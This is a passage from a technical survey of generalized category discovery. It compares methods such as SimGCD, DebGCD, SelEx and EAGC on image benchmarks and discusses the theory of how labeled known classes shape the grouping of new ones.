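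The margin λū is added to the similarity for the correct class, so the loss is low even when the classes are only loosely separated. Take a labeled example with similarities of 0.6 to its own class and 0.4 to one other class, with s = 10 and λ = 1. Its loss is 0.13 without the margin, 0.05 at ū = 0.1 and 0.001 at ū = 0.5. Early in training, ū is high, so the example's label has little effect. As the classifier becomes more certain about the unlabeled data, the margin shrinks and the label has more effect.

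For the new classes, ORCA finds each example's nearest neighbor in the batch and trains the model to assign both to the same class. Another loss term keeps the model from putting all the examples into a few classes.

ORCA's margin does not remove the bias toward known classes. When Wen and colleagues ran ORCA on a DINO backbone, it scored 77.4% on known and 52.0% on new classes of CIFAR-100, and 50.1% and 10.7% on Stanford Cars. *Parametric Information Maximization for Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) lists two versions of ORCA. On CUB, the version with a ViT-B/16 backbone scored 45.6% on known classes and the other scored 20.1%, but they scored almost the same on new classes (31.8% and 31.1%). The ViT-B/16 version scored 25.1% on new classes of Stanford Cars, compared with 10.7% in Wen and colleagues' run, so ORCA's results seem to depend heavily on the setup.

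Wen and colleagues suspect that adjusting a classifier's outputs by hand suits this task poorly because nobody knows how large the new classes are. They also tested DebiasPL, which corrects outputs in a similar way and was designed for classes of uneven size. It beat ORCA on new car models, with 22.1%, but scored only 35.6% on the new classes of ImageNet-100, compared with 63.9% for ORCA.

OpenCon (Sun and Li, 2023) tries to separate the two groups before learning the new classes. It uses the labeled examples to set a similarity threshold, and treats an unlabeled example as new if its similarity to every known class is below that threshold. It then assigns that example to the nearest new-class center and uses a contrastive loss to pull together examples with the same assignment. Like the filtering described earlier, the method depends on how well the threshold separates new examples from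 unusual known ones.

### SimGCD's self-distillation and entropy term

SimGCD trains one classifier for all classes. Wen and colleagues concluded that earlier classifiers had failed because their pseudo-labels were unreliable, so they changed how the system produces them.

Each class k has a learned vector cₖ. For an image with embedding h, the classifier's prediction is

pₖ = exp(cos(h, cₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(h, cⱼ)/τ),

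with τ = 0.1. As in UNO, the prediction for one altered copy of an image is the target for the other. Wen and colleagues call their version self-distillation. The target q uses a lower temperature, which makes it more confident. That temperature falls from 0.07 to 0.04 over the first 30 passes through the data, so early targets are more cautious. At 0.04, a prediction of 60% and 40% becomes a target of 73% and 27%.

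The classifier's loss is

L_cls = (1 − λ)[mean of ℓ(q, p) over all images − εH(p̄)] + λ[mean of ℓ(y, p) over labeled images],

where ℓ is cross-entropy, y is the true label and λ = 0.35. SimGCD adds the contrastive losses of Vaze and colleagues to this. The vector p̄ is the average prediction over the batch, and

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

is its entropy, which is highest when the batch is spread evenly over the classes. The constant ε sets the weight of this term.

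Without the entropy term, the classifier can assign new classes to known ones. Suppose a batch is divided equally among dogs, horses, coyotes and zebras, with only dogs and horses labeled, and the classifier confidently predicts "dog" for every coyote and "horse" for every zebra. Both cross-entropy losses are close to zero, because the labeled images are classified correctly and the two copies of each unlabeled image get the same prediction. The outputs for coyotes and zebras go unused, and using them would barely lower the loss. With the entropy term, the correct solution has a loss lower by 0.69(1 − λ)ε, because its entropy is log 4 = 1.39 instead of log 2 = 0.69.

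The entropy term only favors using all the outputs. Any even split has the same entropy, so the information that coyotes belong together has to come from the embeddings. UNO forces each batch to be split equally among the outputs, whereas SimGCD allows an uneven split but penalizes it. Wen and colleagues think this difference may partly explain why SimGCD does better.

In the experiments, a suitable ε reduced confusion between known and new classes in both directions, and also among new classes. On Herbarium 19, where some species have many more images than others, more new-class images were assigned to known classes, although confusion among the new species still fell. Too large an ε made the predictions on ImageNet-100 less even, although the term is meant to make them more even.

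*Parametric Information Maximization for Generalized Category Discovery* presents a related method that scored 75.7% on known classes and 56.2% on new classes of CUB. SimGCD scored 65.6% and 57.7%, so it did better only on new classes, by 1.5 points.

The table gives accuracy on known and new classes, in that order, for a DINO backbone. Scores in this section use joint matching unless stated otherwise.

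| | ORCA | Semi-supervised k-means | SimGCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 / 52.0 | 76.2 / 66.5 | 81.2 / 77.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 92.6 / 63.9 | 89.8 / 66.3 | 93.1 / 77.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | – | 72.5 / 42.2 | 77.3 / 46.9 |
| CUB | 45.6 / 30.2 | 56.6 / 48.7 | 65.6 / 57.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 50.1 / 10.7 | 57.6 / 29.9 | 71.9 / 45.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 31.8 / 17.1 | 41.1 / 46.9 | 59.1 / 51.8 |
| Herbarium 19 | 30.9 / 15.5 | 51.0 / 27.0 | 58.0 / 36.4 |

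### Trained classifiers or separate clustering

Better embeddings explain only part of SimGCD's lead over semi-supervised k-means. Wen and colleagues trained a version in which the classifier could not alter the embeddings, so both methods used the same ones. The classifier still performed much better. K-means produced clusters of very uneven size, and the classifier improved most on the classes to which k-means assigned too few examples.

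Letting the classifier shape the embeddings added about 15 points on new CIFAR-100 classes, but this only works with good pseudo-labels. With UNO's pseudo-labels, the same change caused a sharp drop on known classes.

Clustering again led on several datasets with two later methods, CMS and SelEx. CMS moves each embedding toward the average of its neighbors during training and clusters the embeddings afterwards. SelEx trains on pseudo-labels at several levels, from broad groups to narrow ones, and ends with a form of semi-supervised k-means. The table gives accuracy on known and new classes with DINO, as listed in *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement*.

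| | SimGCD | CMS | SelEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 / 77.8 | 85.7 / 75.5 | 85.3 / 76.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 93.1 / 77.9 | 95.6 / 79.2 | 93.6 / 77.8 |
| CUB | 65.6 / 57.7 | 76.5 / 64.0 | 75.3 / 72.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 71.9 / 45.0 | 76.1 / 47.6 | 75.6 / 50.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 59.1 / 51.8 | 63.4 / 52.3 | 64.7 / 53.3 |

SelEx beats SimGCD by 15 points on new bird species but by only 1.5 on new aircraft, and SimGCD is slightly ahead on the new classes of CIFAR-100. SelEx also scores 24 points higher on new birds than the method of Vaze and colleagues, although both end with much the same clustering step. How the embeddings are trained therefore seems to matter more than the choice of final step.

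*Prior-Constrained Association Learning for Fine-Grained Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) compares its clustering method with a trained classifier. On new classes, clustering scored higher in all four datasets, including CUB (70.9% to 58.5%) and Stanford Cars (67.0% to 45.6%). On known classes, the classifier scored higher on FGVC-Aircraft (59.8% to 55.3%) and Herbarium 19 (57.9% to 48.5%).

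The scoring method can also change which model ranks higher. On Herbarium 19, Wang and colleagues first matched all outputs to classes jointly, and SimGCD scored 36.7% on new classes while an extended version of SelEx scored 30.1%. When they fixed each known output to its labeled class, SimGCD fell to 17.7% and SelEx only to 28.2%. SimGCD had assigned many plants from new species to known ones, which joint matching had hidden. It still scored much higher than SelEx on known species, at 67.1% compared with 45.2%.

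Clustering looks slightly better for a bank sorting a backlog of fine-grained queries, although all the evidence comes from images. A classifier is more convenient if the bank also needs to handle new messages as they arrive, because it can label each one without clustering everything again.

### Separating likely known examples from likely new ones

DebGCD (2025) starts from the observation that true labels train a classifier more strongly than pseudo-labels do, so a classifier trained on both favors known classes. It adds a second classifier trained on the same kind of target for known and new classes. It also trains one detector per known class to separate that class from everything else. Together, the detectors estimate how likely an unlabeled image is to belong to any known class, and this estimate guides the training.

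DebGCD was more accurate than SimGCD by 9.7 points on known car models and 12.4 points on new ones. On CUB, the gains were 6.2 points on known classes and 5.8 points on new ones. So stronger training for new classes didn't have to reduce accuracy on known ones.

ProtoGCD (2025) addresses two problems: known and new classes are trained differently, and wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves. It trains all class vectors with one objective, uses softer pseudo-labels for uncertain images, and pushes the class vectors apart. It scored 2.9 points higher than SimGCD on known bird species and 2.8 points higher on new ones, but 0.8 points lower on new car models.

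In *Relational Retrieval*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) build on SimGCD and DebGCD's detectors. They argue that existing methods learn too separately from labeled and unlabeled images, so labeled images of dogs don't directly help with unlabeled ones. They also argue that these methods don't account for how a new class relates to the known ones.

For likely known images, their method mixes in part of the embedding of a neighboring image in the batch, often a labeled one, and trains labeled and unlabeled images to respond alike when altered. For likely new images, it computes a signature,

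r(x) = (cos(f(x), p₁), …, cos(f(x), p_C)),

where f(x) is the image's embedding and p₁ to p_C are the centers of the C known classes. Coyotes might all be close to dogs, less close to horses and far from buses. The loss reduces the distance ‖r(xᵢ) − r(xⱼ)‖² between two images' signatures, with more weight on pairs that look new and already have similar embeddings.

This raised DebGCD's scores on CUB from 71.8% to 73.2% for known classes and from 63.5% to 64.8% for new ones. Without the signature loss, new-class accuracy was 61.5%, so the signatures appear to help. On new car and aircraft classes, however, the gain over DebGCD was only 0.4 points. SimGCD's accuracy on those classes had a standard deviation of more than 2 points across runs, and if these methods vary as much, a 0.4-point gain is weak evidence of an improvement.

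### Keeping the training signals apart

*The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement* traces the problem to the gradients that update the network. It reports that noisy gradients from unlabeled images disturb the learning of known classes, in addition to the pull of known classes on new ones described earlier. Its remedy, EAGC, has one component to address each problem and can be added to existing methods.

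The first part trains a reference network on the labeled images alone. During the main training, it pulls each labeled image's embedding toward the one that the reference network gives it. The second part weakens the gradient of an unlabeled image in the directions that known classes occupy, by an amount proportional to

τ = 1 − E(z)/Ē,

where E(z) is the share of the image's embedding z that lies in those directions and Ē is the average share for labeled images. If Ē is 0.8 and a coyote has E = 0.6, then τ = 0.25. An unlabeled dog with E = 0.8 has τ = 0, so its gradient stays as it was. This distinction matters. Applying the same reduction to every unlabeled image lowered SelEx with EAGC from 83.7% to 76.6% on known cars and from 57.0% to 50.9% on new ones.

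Across four methods and five datasets, adding EAGC raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points on known classes and 4.3 on new ones. On CUB, adding it to SelEx raised accuracy on new species from 72.8% to 87.9% but lowered accuracy on known species from 75.3% to 73.9%. On CIFAR-100, however, it lowered SelEx's accuracy on new classes from 76.3% to 69.7%.

The diagnosis doesn't fully explain these gains. One of the paper's measures is how far unlabeled images turn the gradient away from its supervised direction, on a scale from 0 to 2. On CUB, it was 0.27 for SimGCD but only 0.0005 for SelEx, so SelEx had almost no disturbance to correct. Yet the reference network alone raised SelEx's accuracy on new birds to 85.9%. Perhaps the network helps mainly by keeping useful features in the embedding, regardless of any gradient disturbance.

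Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Recognition Meets Discovery*, argue that recognizing known classes and discovering new ones need different parts of the embedding. They used singular value decomposition to order the directions in a trained SimGCD model's embeddings by how much the data vary along them. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the leading directions raised accuracy on known classes by 2.9 points but lowered it on new classes by 24.7. Keeping only the remaining directions raised accuracy on new classes by 4.1 points and slightly lowered it on known classes.

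Their method applies the supervised contrastive loss to the leading directions and the self-supervised one to the rest. It recomputes the directions every five passes. It also groups images that probably belong to new classes by their similarities to known classes, much as Xu and colleagues do.

Adding the method to SimGCD raised known-class accuracy on CUB from 65.6% to 76.6% and new-class accuracy from 57.7% to 60.9%. Known classes gained more, although the method is meant to protect new ones. Liu and colleagues also tried swapping the two losses, which gave 70.2% on known and 63.2% on new classes. If new classes depended on keeping the self-supervised loss in the remaining directions, the swap should have lowered their accuracy. The split seems useful, but the explanation for it has less support than the first experiment suggests.

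The table compares these remedies on a DINO backbone, again with known classes first. "Relational" is the method of Xu and colleagues, and "split directions" is that of Liu and colleagues.

| | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 65.6 / 57.7 | 71.9 / 45.0 | 59.1 / 51.8 | 81.2 / 77.8 | 93.1 / 77.9 |
| ProtoGCD | 68.5 / 60.5 | 73.7 / 44.2 | 62.5 / 53.9 | 82.9 / 80.0 | 92.2 / 79.9 |
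| DebGCD | 71.8 / 63.5 | 81.6 / 57.4 | 63.9 / 60.6 | 84.6 / 79.9 | 94.3 / 81.6 |
| Relational | 73.2 / 64.8 | 81.0 / 57.8 | 65.5 / 61.0 | 85.1 / 81.0 | 93.8 / 82.1 |
| SimGCD + EAGC | 71.0 / 64.3 | 76.0 / 56.6 | 60.4 / 56.3 | 84.1 / 81.0 | 93.9 / 78.3 |
| SimGCD + split directions | 76.6 / 60.9 | 80.6 / 50.6 | 62.3 / 52.8 | 82.2 / 79.6 | 93.5 / 80.2 |

DebGCD's classifier now beats SelEx on new classes of cars and aircraft, but not on new classes of birds. Most of the improvement over SimGCD came from DebGCD. Adding the split directions to DebGCD instead of SimGCD gained at most 1 point on any dataset.

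### Matching the share of known examples

All the scores in that table come from joint matching, which can hide the very errors these remedies should reduce. Wang and colleagues designed a remedy with this in mind, called MMO. It adds a loss that compares the average probability assigned to all known classes with the estimated share of known examples in the unlabeled data:

L = −p_known log q̄_known − p_new log q̄_new.

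Here the p values are the estimated shares and the q̄ values are the average predicted probabilities. If known species make up 35% of the unlabeled plants but the classifier gives them 60% of its probability, the loss pushes the excess toward the new species. This loss controls the total probability for each group, whereas SimGCD's entropy term concerns the spread over individual classes. A second loss makes the vectors of new classes more different from each other.

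With known outputs fixed, MMO lowered SimGCD's accuracy on known species in Herbarium 19 from 67.1% to 48.6% but raised it on new species from 17.7% to 39.8%. Overall accuracy rose from 35.0% to 42.9%. Across 28 combinations of method and dataset, MMO improved accuracy on new classes by an average of 6.5 points with fixed outputs but only 2.6 with joint matching. Joint matching may also understate the gains from other remedies.

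The loss requires the share of examples from known classes as an input. In the benchmark, half the images of each known class are labeled, so the share follows from the size of the labeled set. When Wang and colleagues estimated the share from the data instead, they got 63%, far above the true 35%. With that estimate, new-class accuracy with a CLIP backbone was 32.7%, compared with 43.6% with the correct share and 12.6% without MMO. A bank could probably get a better estimate by having staff check a random sample of its traffic.

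### The strongest current results

With a DINOv2 backbone, SelEx with EAGC reaches 82.3% accuracy on known bird species and 92.9% on new ones in CUB. The corresponding figures are 92.7% and 81.7% for car models, and 81.8% and 86.5% for aircraft. Its overall accuracy on CUB is 89.4%, slightly below the 90.7% that He and colleagues list for HypCD with the same backbone.

On CUB, these scores no longer show a bias toward known classes, and accuracy is now lower on known species than on new ones. Joint matching is unlikely to be the reason, because the extended version of SelEx that Wang and colleagues tested still got 67.6% on known birds and 73.7% on new ones when the known outputs were fixed and the scoring set was unchanged.

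For ordinary photographs, SelEx with EAGC, using DINO, reaches 96.2% accuracy on the known classes of ImageNet-100 and 86.5% on the new ones. GET, which uses CLIP and also text, reaches 95.7% and 92.0%. On CIFAR-100, SimGCD with DINOv2 has an overall accuracy of 88.5%. Among methods using DINO, EAGC combined with SPTNet, which also learns small changes to the input images, has the best balance, with 84.3% on known classes and 83.5% on new ones.

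Large datasets with many classes remain much harder. On ImageNet-1K, SimGCD with MMO and a CLIP backbone scores 85.1% on known classes and 43.4% on new ones when the known outputs are fixed. On Herbarium 19, a refined version of GET with MMO achieves the best result under the same scoring, with 67.5% on known species and 44.8% on new ones.

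## Which grouping counts as correct, and when known classes reveal it

The bank could sort its log by what went wrong, by the product involved, or by how angry the customers are. Each way gives groups that a person would recognize, and the unlabeled queries don't show which grouping the bank wants. A red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere present the same problem, because they split equally well by color and by shape.

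Knowing the number of groups helps choose between possible groupings only if they have different numbers of groups. It can distinguish grouping aircraft by manufacturer from the finer grouping by model, but it doesn't help choose between color and shape for the four objects, because both split them into two groups.

The labeled classes should supply the criterion for grouping the unlabeled data. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that has labels for spaghetti and penne. A system should learn from these labels to group macaroni and fusilli by shape, even though grouping them by packet color would also be valid.

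### Four groupings of the same images

To test whether systems can do this, Vaze and colleagues built Clevr-4, a dataset of about 8,400 computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains one to ten objects, all with the same shape, color and texture. Shape, color, texture and count each have ten possible values, so the number of classes doesn't indicate which grouping is wanted. The four attributes are also independent, so knowing the objects' shape doesn't help predict their color.

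They first ran k-means, without any labels, on the embeddings of ten pre-trained backbones. The table gives the accuracy in percent for five of the backbones, where chance is about 10%. MAE is a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Backbone | Texture | Shape | Color | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 16.0 | 86.2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| DINOv2 | 11.6 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
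| CLIP | 12.4 | 78.7 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K labels | 11.8 | 96.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| MAE | 15.1 | 13.5 | 64.7 | 13.9 |

Nine of the ten backbones gave groups based mainly on shape, and the tenth, MAE, mainly on color. A better backbone would not solve the problem, because a clustering that recovered shape perfectly would still score only about 10% on each of the other three groupings. Its average would be 32.5%, slightly below the 33.5% that DINOv2 already reaches.

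MAE's embeddings contain some of the other attributes. When Vaze and colleagues removed the three directions along which the embeddings vary most, k-means became almost seven times as accurate at grouping images by shape.

Ordinary benchmarks can conceal this problem. On the bird species of CUB, k-means on DINOv2 embeddings scores 67.6% without any labels, and the contrastive fine-tuning described earlier raises this only to 71.9%. DINOv2 happens to favor the grouping that the benchmark rewards, so a high score on CUB is weak evidence that a method learned the criterion from the labels. Stanford Cars is a better test, because fine-tuning raises accuracy there from 29.4% to 65.7%. (Fine-tuning also uses the unlabeled images, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.)

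### How labels convey a criterion

Suppose the known classes in Clevr-4 are textures. The scenes labeled "metal" come in every color, shape and count, so a system that learns to put them in one class has to ignore those three attributes. Variation within a known class therefore helps identify the grouping criterion as much as differences between classes do. If every metal object were red and every rubber object blue, the labels would fit a grouping by color just as well.

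This is the same loss of within-class detail that hurt transfer on Banking. Ignoring a detail helps if it is also irrelevant to the new classes, but hurts if the new classes differ in it.

When Vaze and colleagues used labels only in the final clustering step, running semi-supervised k-means on frozen embeddings, the labels improved some groupings but did not overcome the backbones' biases. Training the network on the labels works much better. The table gives SimGCD's accuracy on all unlabeled images, with five of the ten classes in each grouping labeled.

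| Starting network | Texture | Shape | Color | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no pre-training | 58.1 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 67.6 |
| MAE | 54.1 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 | 76.5 | 99.9 | 87.4 | 51.3 |

With labels for five colors, DINOv2 rose from 11.6% to 87.4% on color. But pre-training still matters. On count, a small network with no pre-training beat DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million images, by 16 points. The networks differ in architecture, so pre-training may not explain the whole gap.

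The remaining errors are mostly on new classes. Starting from the ResNet-18, SimGCD correctly classified 95.0% of images from known texture classes but only 40.2% from new ones. For count, it got 95.7% right on known classes and 53.9% on new ones. The same network can tell all these classes apart, since it reached 99.1% on texture and 96.8% on count when trained with labels for all ten classes.

Only scenes with one to five objects had count labels, but the embeddings also put scenes with six to ten objects in the right order. This suggests that the system had still learned from the labels that the number of objects was the criterion, although it could not separate the six-to-ten scenes into the correct counts.

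Better pseudo-labels help with that. Vaze and colleagues' method, μGCD, takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly updated average of the network's past weights, which makes them less sensitive to noise. It raised accuracy to 55.5% on new textures and 65.2% on new counts.

The way images are altered for contrastive training also influences which criterion the network uses to group them. If the altered copies of an image differ in color, the network learns to ignore color. In a test of contrastive fine-tuning, random color changes lowered accuracy on color from 84.5% to 26.1%, and masking out part of each image lowered accuracy on count from 65.2% to 46.6%. A developer who uses standard alterations without considering the task may therefore rule out the grouping the user wants.

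### When known and new classes share features

*Meta Discovery* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2021) expresses the assumption that known and new classes are similar in kind as a mathematical condition for the pure setting.

They measure how much classes overlap. Let π be a feature map, which turns each input into a short vector, and let Rᵢ be the region that class i occupies after this step. The overlap is

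τ(π) = max over i ≠ j of P(Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ),

the largest probability that an example falls in a region shared by two classes. The problem is solvable in their sense under four conditions:

1. The known and new classes have no classes or inputs in common.
2. In the original inputs, neither the known nor the new classes overlap completely.
3. Some feature maps keep the known classes as separate as they were in the inputs, and some do the same for the new classes. Call these two sets of maps Π_L and Π_U.
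4. At least one map belongs to both sets, so Π_L ∩ Π_U ≠ ∅.

The system looks for the map with the smallest total overlap,

J(π) = τ_L(π) + τ_U(π),

where τ_L is the overlap among known classes and τ_U the overlap among new ones. The proof is short. A map in both sets makes each term as small as it can be, so any map with the smallest total must also be in both sets. It therefore keeps the new classes as separate as possible. If they did not overlap in the inputs, they don't overlap in the features either.

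Chi and colleagues also prove that known classes can hurt when the fourth condition fails. Suppose there are only two maps. Map A gives an overlap of 0 for the known classes and 0.1 for the new ones, while map B gives 0.3 for the known classes and 0 for the new ones. A system that minimizes the total overlap picks A, even though B separates the new classes perfectly. Chi and colleagues call this result an impossibility theorem, but it applies only to systems that minimize this total. A system that ignored the known classes could still pick B.

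They expect the fourth condition to hold when someone collects the known and new examples in the same place and for the same purpose. For example, botanists on a field trip may pick up unfamiliar plants along with the ones they are studying. The bank's labeled and unlabeled queries both come from its chatbot, so they probably share useful features too.

Shared features don't determine which grouping is correct, though. A map that keeps both color and shape leaves no overlap between red and blue objects, and none between cubes and spheres. It meets the conditions for either grouping, so the theorem doesn't determine which to choose. Chi and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with objects that can be grouped by color, shape or frame, but leave a formal definition of such a "clustering rule" to future work.

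They do offer a practical remedy. Their system learns from many small practice tasks made from labeled images, and the images in each task should follow the same rule. To find such images, they train several classifiers on the known classes and penalize them for relying on the same features. They then group the images by which classifier is most confident of the correct class. Compared with random practice tasks, this raised accuracy in 15 of 16 tests with one or five examples of each new class, though the average change was only about 2 points.

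### A graph of altered images

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?*, analyze how known classes change the embedding of new ones. They imagine a graph in which every possible altered copy of every image is a point. The link between two points x and x′ has the weight

w(x, x′) = α Σ_c E[T(x|a) T(x′|b)] + β E[T(x|u) T(x′|u)].

Here T(x|a) is the probability that altering image a produces x. In the first term, a and b are two random labeled images of known class c. In the second, u is a random unlabeled image. Two points have a strong link if they are likely to be altered copies of the same unlabeled image, or of any two labeled images in the same class. The constants α and β weight the two terms.

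Let w(x) be the total weight of the links at x, and let à be the matrix with entries w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)). Sun and colleagues approximate this large matrix with a table F that has only k columns, by minimizing

‖Ã − FFᵀ‖².

If the row of F for point x is √w(x) · f(x), where f(x) is the embedding of x, expanding the square gives

constant − 2 Σ w(x, x′) f(x)ᵀf(x′) + Σ w(x) w(x′) (f(x)ᵀf(x′))².

Sun and colleagues call this the NCD spectral contrastive loss. The first sum rewards similar embeddings for linked points, and the second penalizes similarity between all pairs. Minimizing the loss is equivalent to factorizing the matrix, and the best solution consists of the matrix's top k singular vectors, which capture its strongest patterns. We can therefore work out the final embedding from the graph without training a network.

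### Red and gray cylinders

Sun and colleagues apply this to the four unlabeled objects from the start of this section. The user wants to group them by color, and the known class is either a red cylinder or a gray one.

In their simplified model, an alteration turns one object into another with relative probability 1 if the two share both color and shape, τ_c if they share only color, τ_s if they share only shape, and 0 if they share neither. With τ_c = 0.2 and τ_s = 0.25, shape is the slightly stronger similarity. The red cylinder then has a link of 0.2 to each red object, and the gray cylinder has no link to any of the four.

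The patterns are the eigenvectors of the 5 × 5 matrix of these probabilities, and the eigenvalues measure their strength. (The graph's own matrix is the square of this one, which has the same patterns in the same order.)

| Pattern among the unlabeled objects | Strength with gray cylinder | Strength with red cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| All four on the same side | 1.45 | 1.54 |
| Red against blue | 0.95 | 1.12 |
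| Cubes against spheres | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The embedding has two dimensions, so it keeps the two strongest patterns. With the gray cylinder, these are the first and third rows of the table. The two cubes then have identical embeddings, as do the two spheres, so no classifier can separate red from blue. With the red cylinder, the color pattern is stronger than the shape pattern, so the two red objects have identical embeddings, as do the two blue ones.

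The link doesn't have to be as strong as 0.2. The order of the patterns changes when the link exceeds

(τ_s − τ_c) √(2τ_c/(2τ_c − τ_s)),

which is about 0.08 here. The closer color and shape are in strength, the less help the system needs.

A known class can also lead to the wrong grouping. With the two values swapped, so that τ_c = 0.25 and τ_s = 0.2, the unlabeled objects split by color without a known class, and they still do when the known class is a gray cylinder. But if the known class is a gray cube, it links the red cube to the blue one, and the embedding splits the objects by shape instead.

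In this example, however, the label has no effect, because only one image is labeled and the label can't link it to another. An unlabeled red cylinder would have had the same effect, so the example shows the value of a related image rather than a label.

Experiments on CIFAR separate the two effects. The table gives accuracy on new classes for the spectral loss followed by k-means.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, 5 new | CIFAR-100, 20 new | CIFAR-100, 50 new |
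|---|---|---|---|
| New-class images only | 92.4 | 72.7 | 51.8 |
| Plus known-class images without labels | 93.7 | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| Plus the labels of those images | 97.5 | 85.9 | 64.0 |

Adding the images without labels changed the scores little, though it lowered one by 4 points. Adding the labels raised them by 4, 17 and 11 points, so nearly all the benefit on real photographs came from the labels. The 64.0% is slightly higher than the 62.3% that UNO reached with longer training, so the loss is useful in practice as well as convenient for proofs.

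### The ignorance space

The general theorem covers any number of images. Let y be a list with a 1 for each unlabeled image in the wanted class and a 0 for every other unlabeled image. Sun and colleagues measure how badly the best linear function of the embedding reproduces this list:

R(y) = min over μ of ‖y − Uμ‖²,

where each row of U is the embedding of one unlabeled image, up to scaling. The embedding keeps the k strongest patterns and discards the rest. Let U₋ and L₋ hold the values of the discarded patterns on the unlabeled and labeled images. The theorem states that

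R(y) ≤ ‖(I − P) U₋ᵀ y‖²,

where P is the projection onto the span of the rows of L₋.

Sun and colleagues call U₋ᵀy, the part of the wanted grouping that lies in the discarded patterns, the "ignorance space". The factor I − P removes whatever the labeled images can account for. This is possible because only errors on unlabeled images count, so the linear function can take any values on the labeled images, and that freedom can make up for some of what the embedding lacks.

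With the gray cylinder, the embedding discards the color pattern, and the ignorance vector has length 1. The gray cylinder has a value of 0 in that pattern, so it cancels none of the vector, and R(y) = 1. With the red cylinder, the ignorance vector still has length 0.89, but it lies entirely in a discarded pattern that includes the red cylinder. The cylinder therefore cancels it completely, and R(y) = 0.

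A second theorem turns this into a bound on the number of errors E among M unlabeled images from C new classes of equal size. Up to small terms,

E ≤ (2M/C) · [Σ_c g_c (1 − κ_c²) + ‖Ã − Ā‖/(σ_k − σ_{k+1})].

For each new class c, g_c is the share of its list y that falls in the discarded patterns, and κ_c is the "coverage", the cosine between the ignorance vector and what the labeled images add. The known classes don't help when κ = 0 and make up for everything the embedding discarded when κ = 1. The last term accounts for a simplification that replaces the matrix with Ā, in which every labeled image has the average links of all the labeled images. In that term, σ_k is the strength of the weakest pattern kept and σ_{k+1} is the strength of the strongest one discarded. The bound is loose if the labeled images differ greatly in their links or if those two strengths are close.

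### A good embedding can still give the wrong clusters

The bound concerns the best possible linear probe, which is an easier test than clustering. The difference matters here because one embedding can allow perfect linear classifiers for several groupings at once.

If the embedding in the gray-cylinder example had four dimensions instead of two, it would keep both the color pattern and the shape pattern. One linear classifier could separate red from blue without error, and another could separate cubes from spheres, so R(y) would be 0 for either grouping. K-means with two clusters would still split the objects by shape, because the shape pattern has a strength of 1.05 and the color pattern only 0.95. The sum of squared distances, which k-means minimizes, would be 0.90 for the split by shape and 1.10 for the split by color. A user who wanted the objects grouped by color would therefore get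 them grouped by shape, even though the theorem would guarantee perfect results for color.

The analysis also assumes that training fully minimizes the loss. The graph alone would then determine the distances between embeddings, and the starting network would make no difference. SimGCD uses a different loss, but its results on Clevr-4 suggest that this assumption is unrealistic, since its accuracy when grouping by count ranged from 51.3% to 67.6% depending on the starting network. The theory doesn't account for what a backbone learned earlier, yet nearly all current methods for images start from a pretrained backbone.

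### Labels in mixed data

*A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning* (Sun, Shi and Li, 2023) extends the analysis to mixed data and addresses two of these weaknesses. It studies the effect of labeling images already in the graph, which separates the effect of a label from that of an extra image. It also measures the embedding in a way closer to k-means.

For one known class, labeling changes the graph's matrix from A to

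A + δ l lᵀ.

The constant δ sets the weight of the labels, and l lists how strongly each point is connected to the labeled images. In the example, cubes are the known class, and spheres and cylinders are new. The cubes and spheres are red or blue, while the cylinders have little in common with either. Color is the stronger similarity this time, so without labels the red cubes tend to group with the red spheres.

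The labels link red cubes to blue cubes. Both colors contribute equally to l, so a pattern with opposite signs for red and blue cancels out in lᵀ, and the new term does not strengthen it. The new term does strengthen the pattern that separates cubes from spheres. The spheres therefore become easier to group, although none is labeled, and the cylinders benefit much less.

To measure this, Sun and colleagues divide the spread within the true classes by the spread between them:

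Q = Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ‖zᵢ − μ_c‖² / Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − μ‖².

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, μ_c is the center of class c, n_c is its size and μ is the center of all the data. A lower Q means tighter and better separated classes. They prove that labels contribute to lowering Q through class c if

connection of c to the labeled data > similarity within c − similarity between c and other classes.

The right side is large for a class that already forms a distinct cluster, so such a class has little to gain. In an example from Sun and colleagues, labeling traffic lights teaches the system that red and green lights belong together, which may help it group red apples with green ones. The labels help little with flowers, because flowers have almost no connection to traffic lights and already cluster well.

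The proof assumes that the labels change the graph only slightly, that the kept patterns are much stronger than the discarded ones, and that all images in a class have the same connection to the labeled data. The last assumption is doubtful for the bank, because only some queries about found cards mention a lost card.

The link from Q to actual errors is also weak. Sun and colleagues show that Q limits the harmonic mean of the error rates over all pairs of classes, up to a constant factor. The smallest values dominate a harmonic mean, so the mean could be low even if the system confuses one pair of intents half the time. If one pair had an error rate of 1% and another 50%, the harmonic mean would be only 2%. The error rates also use the true class centers, counting images that are closer to another class's center than to their own, whereas k-means has to find its own centers.

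The mixed-data version of the spectral loss reached 52.0% accuracy on the new classes of CIFAR-100, compared with 47.8% for OpenCon, but was slightly less accurate on the known classes, at 68.2% compared with 69.1%.

A bank could not use the condition to decide in advance whether its labels will help. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the condition requires the links between all altered examples, which are usually impossible to compute, and ordinary alterations such as cropping rarely turn one object into another. The condition also depends on the similarity within and between the true new classes, which the bank would know only after sorting the log correctly.

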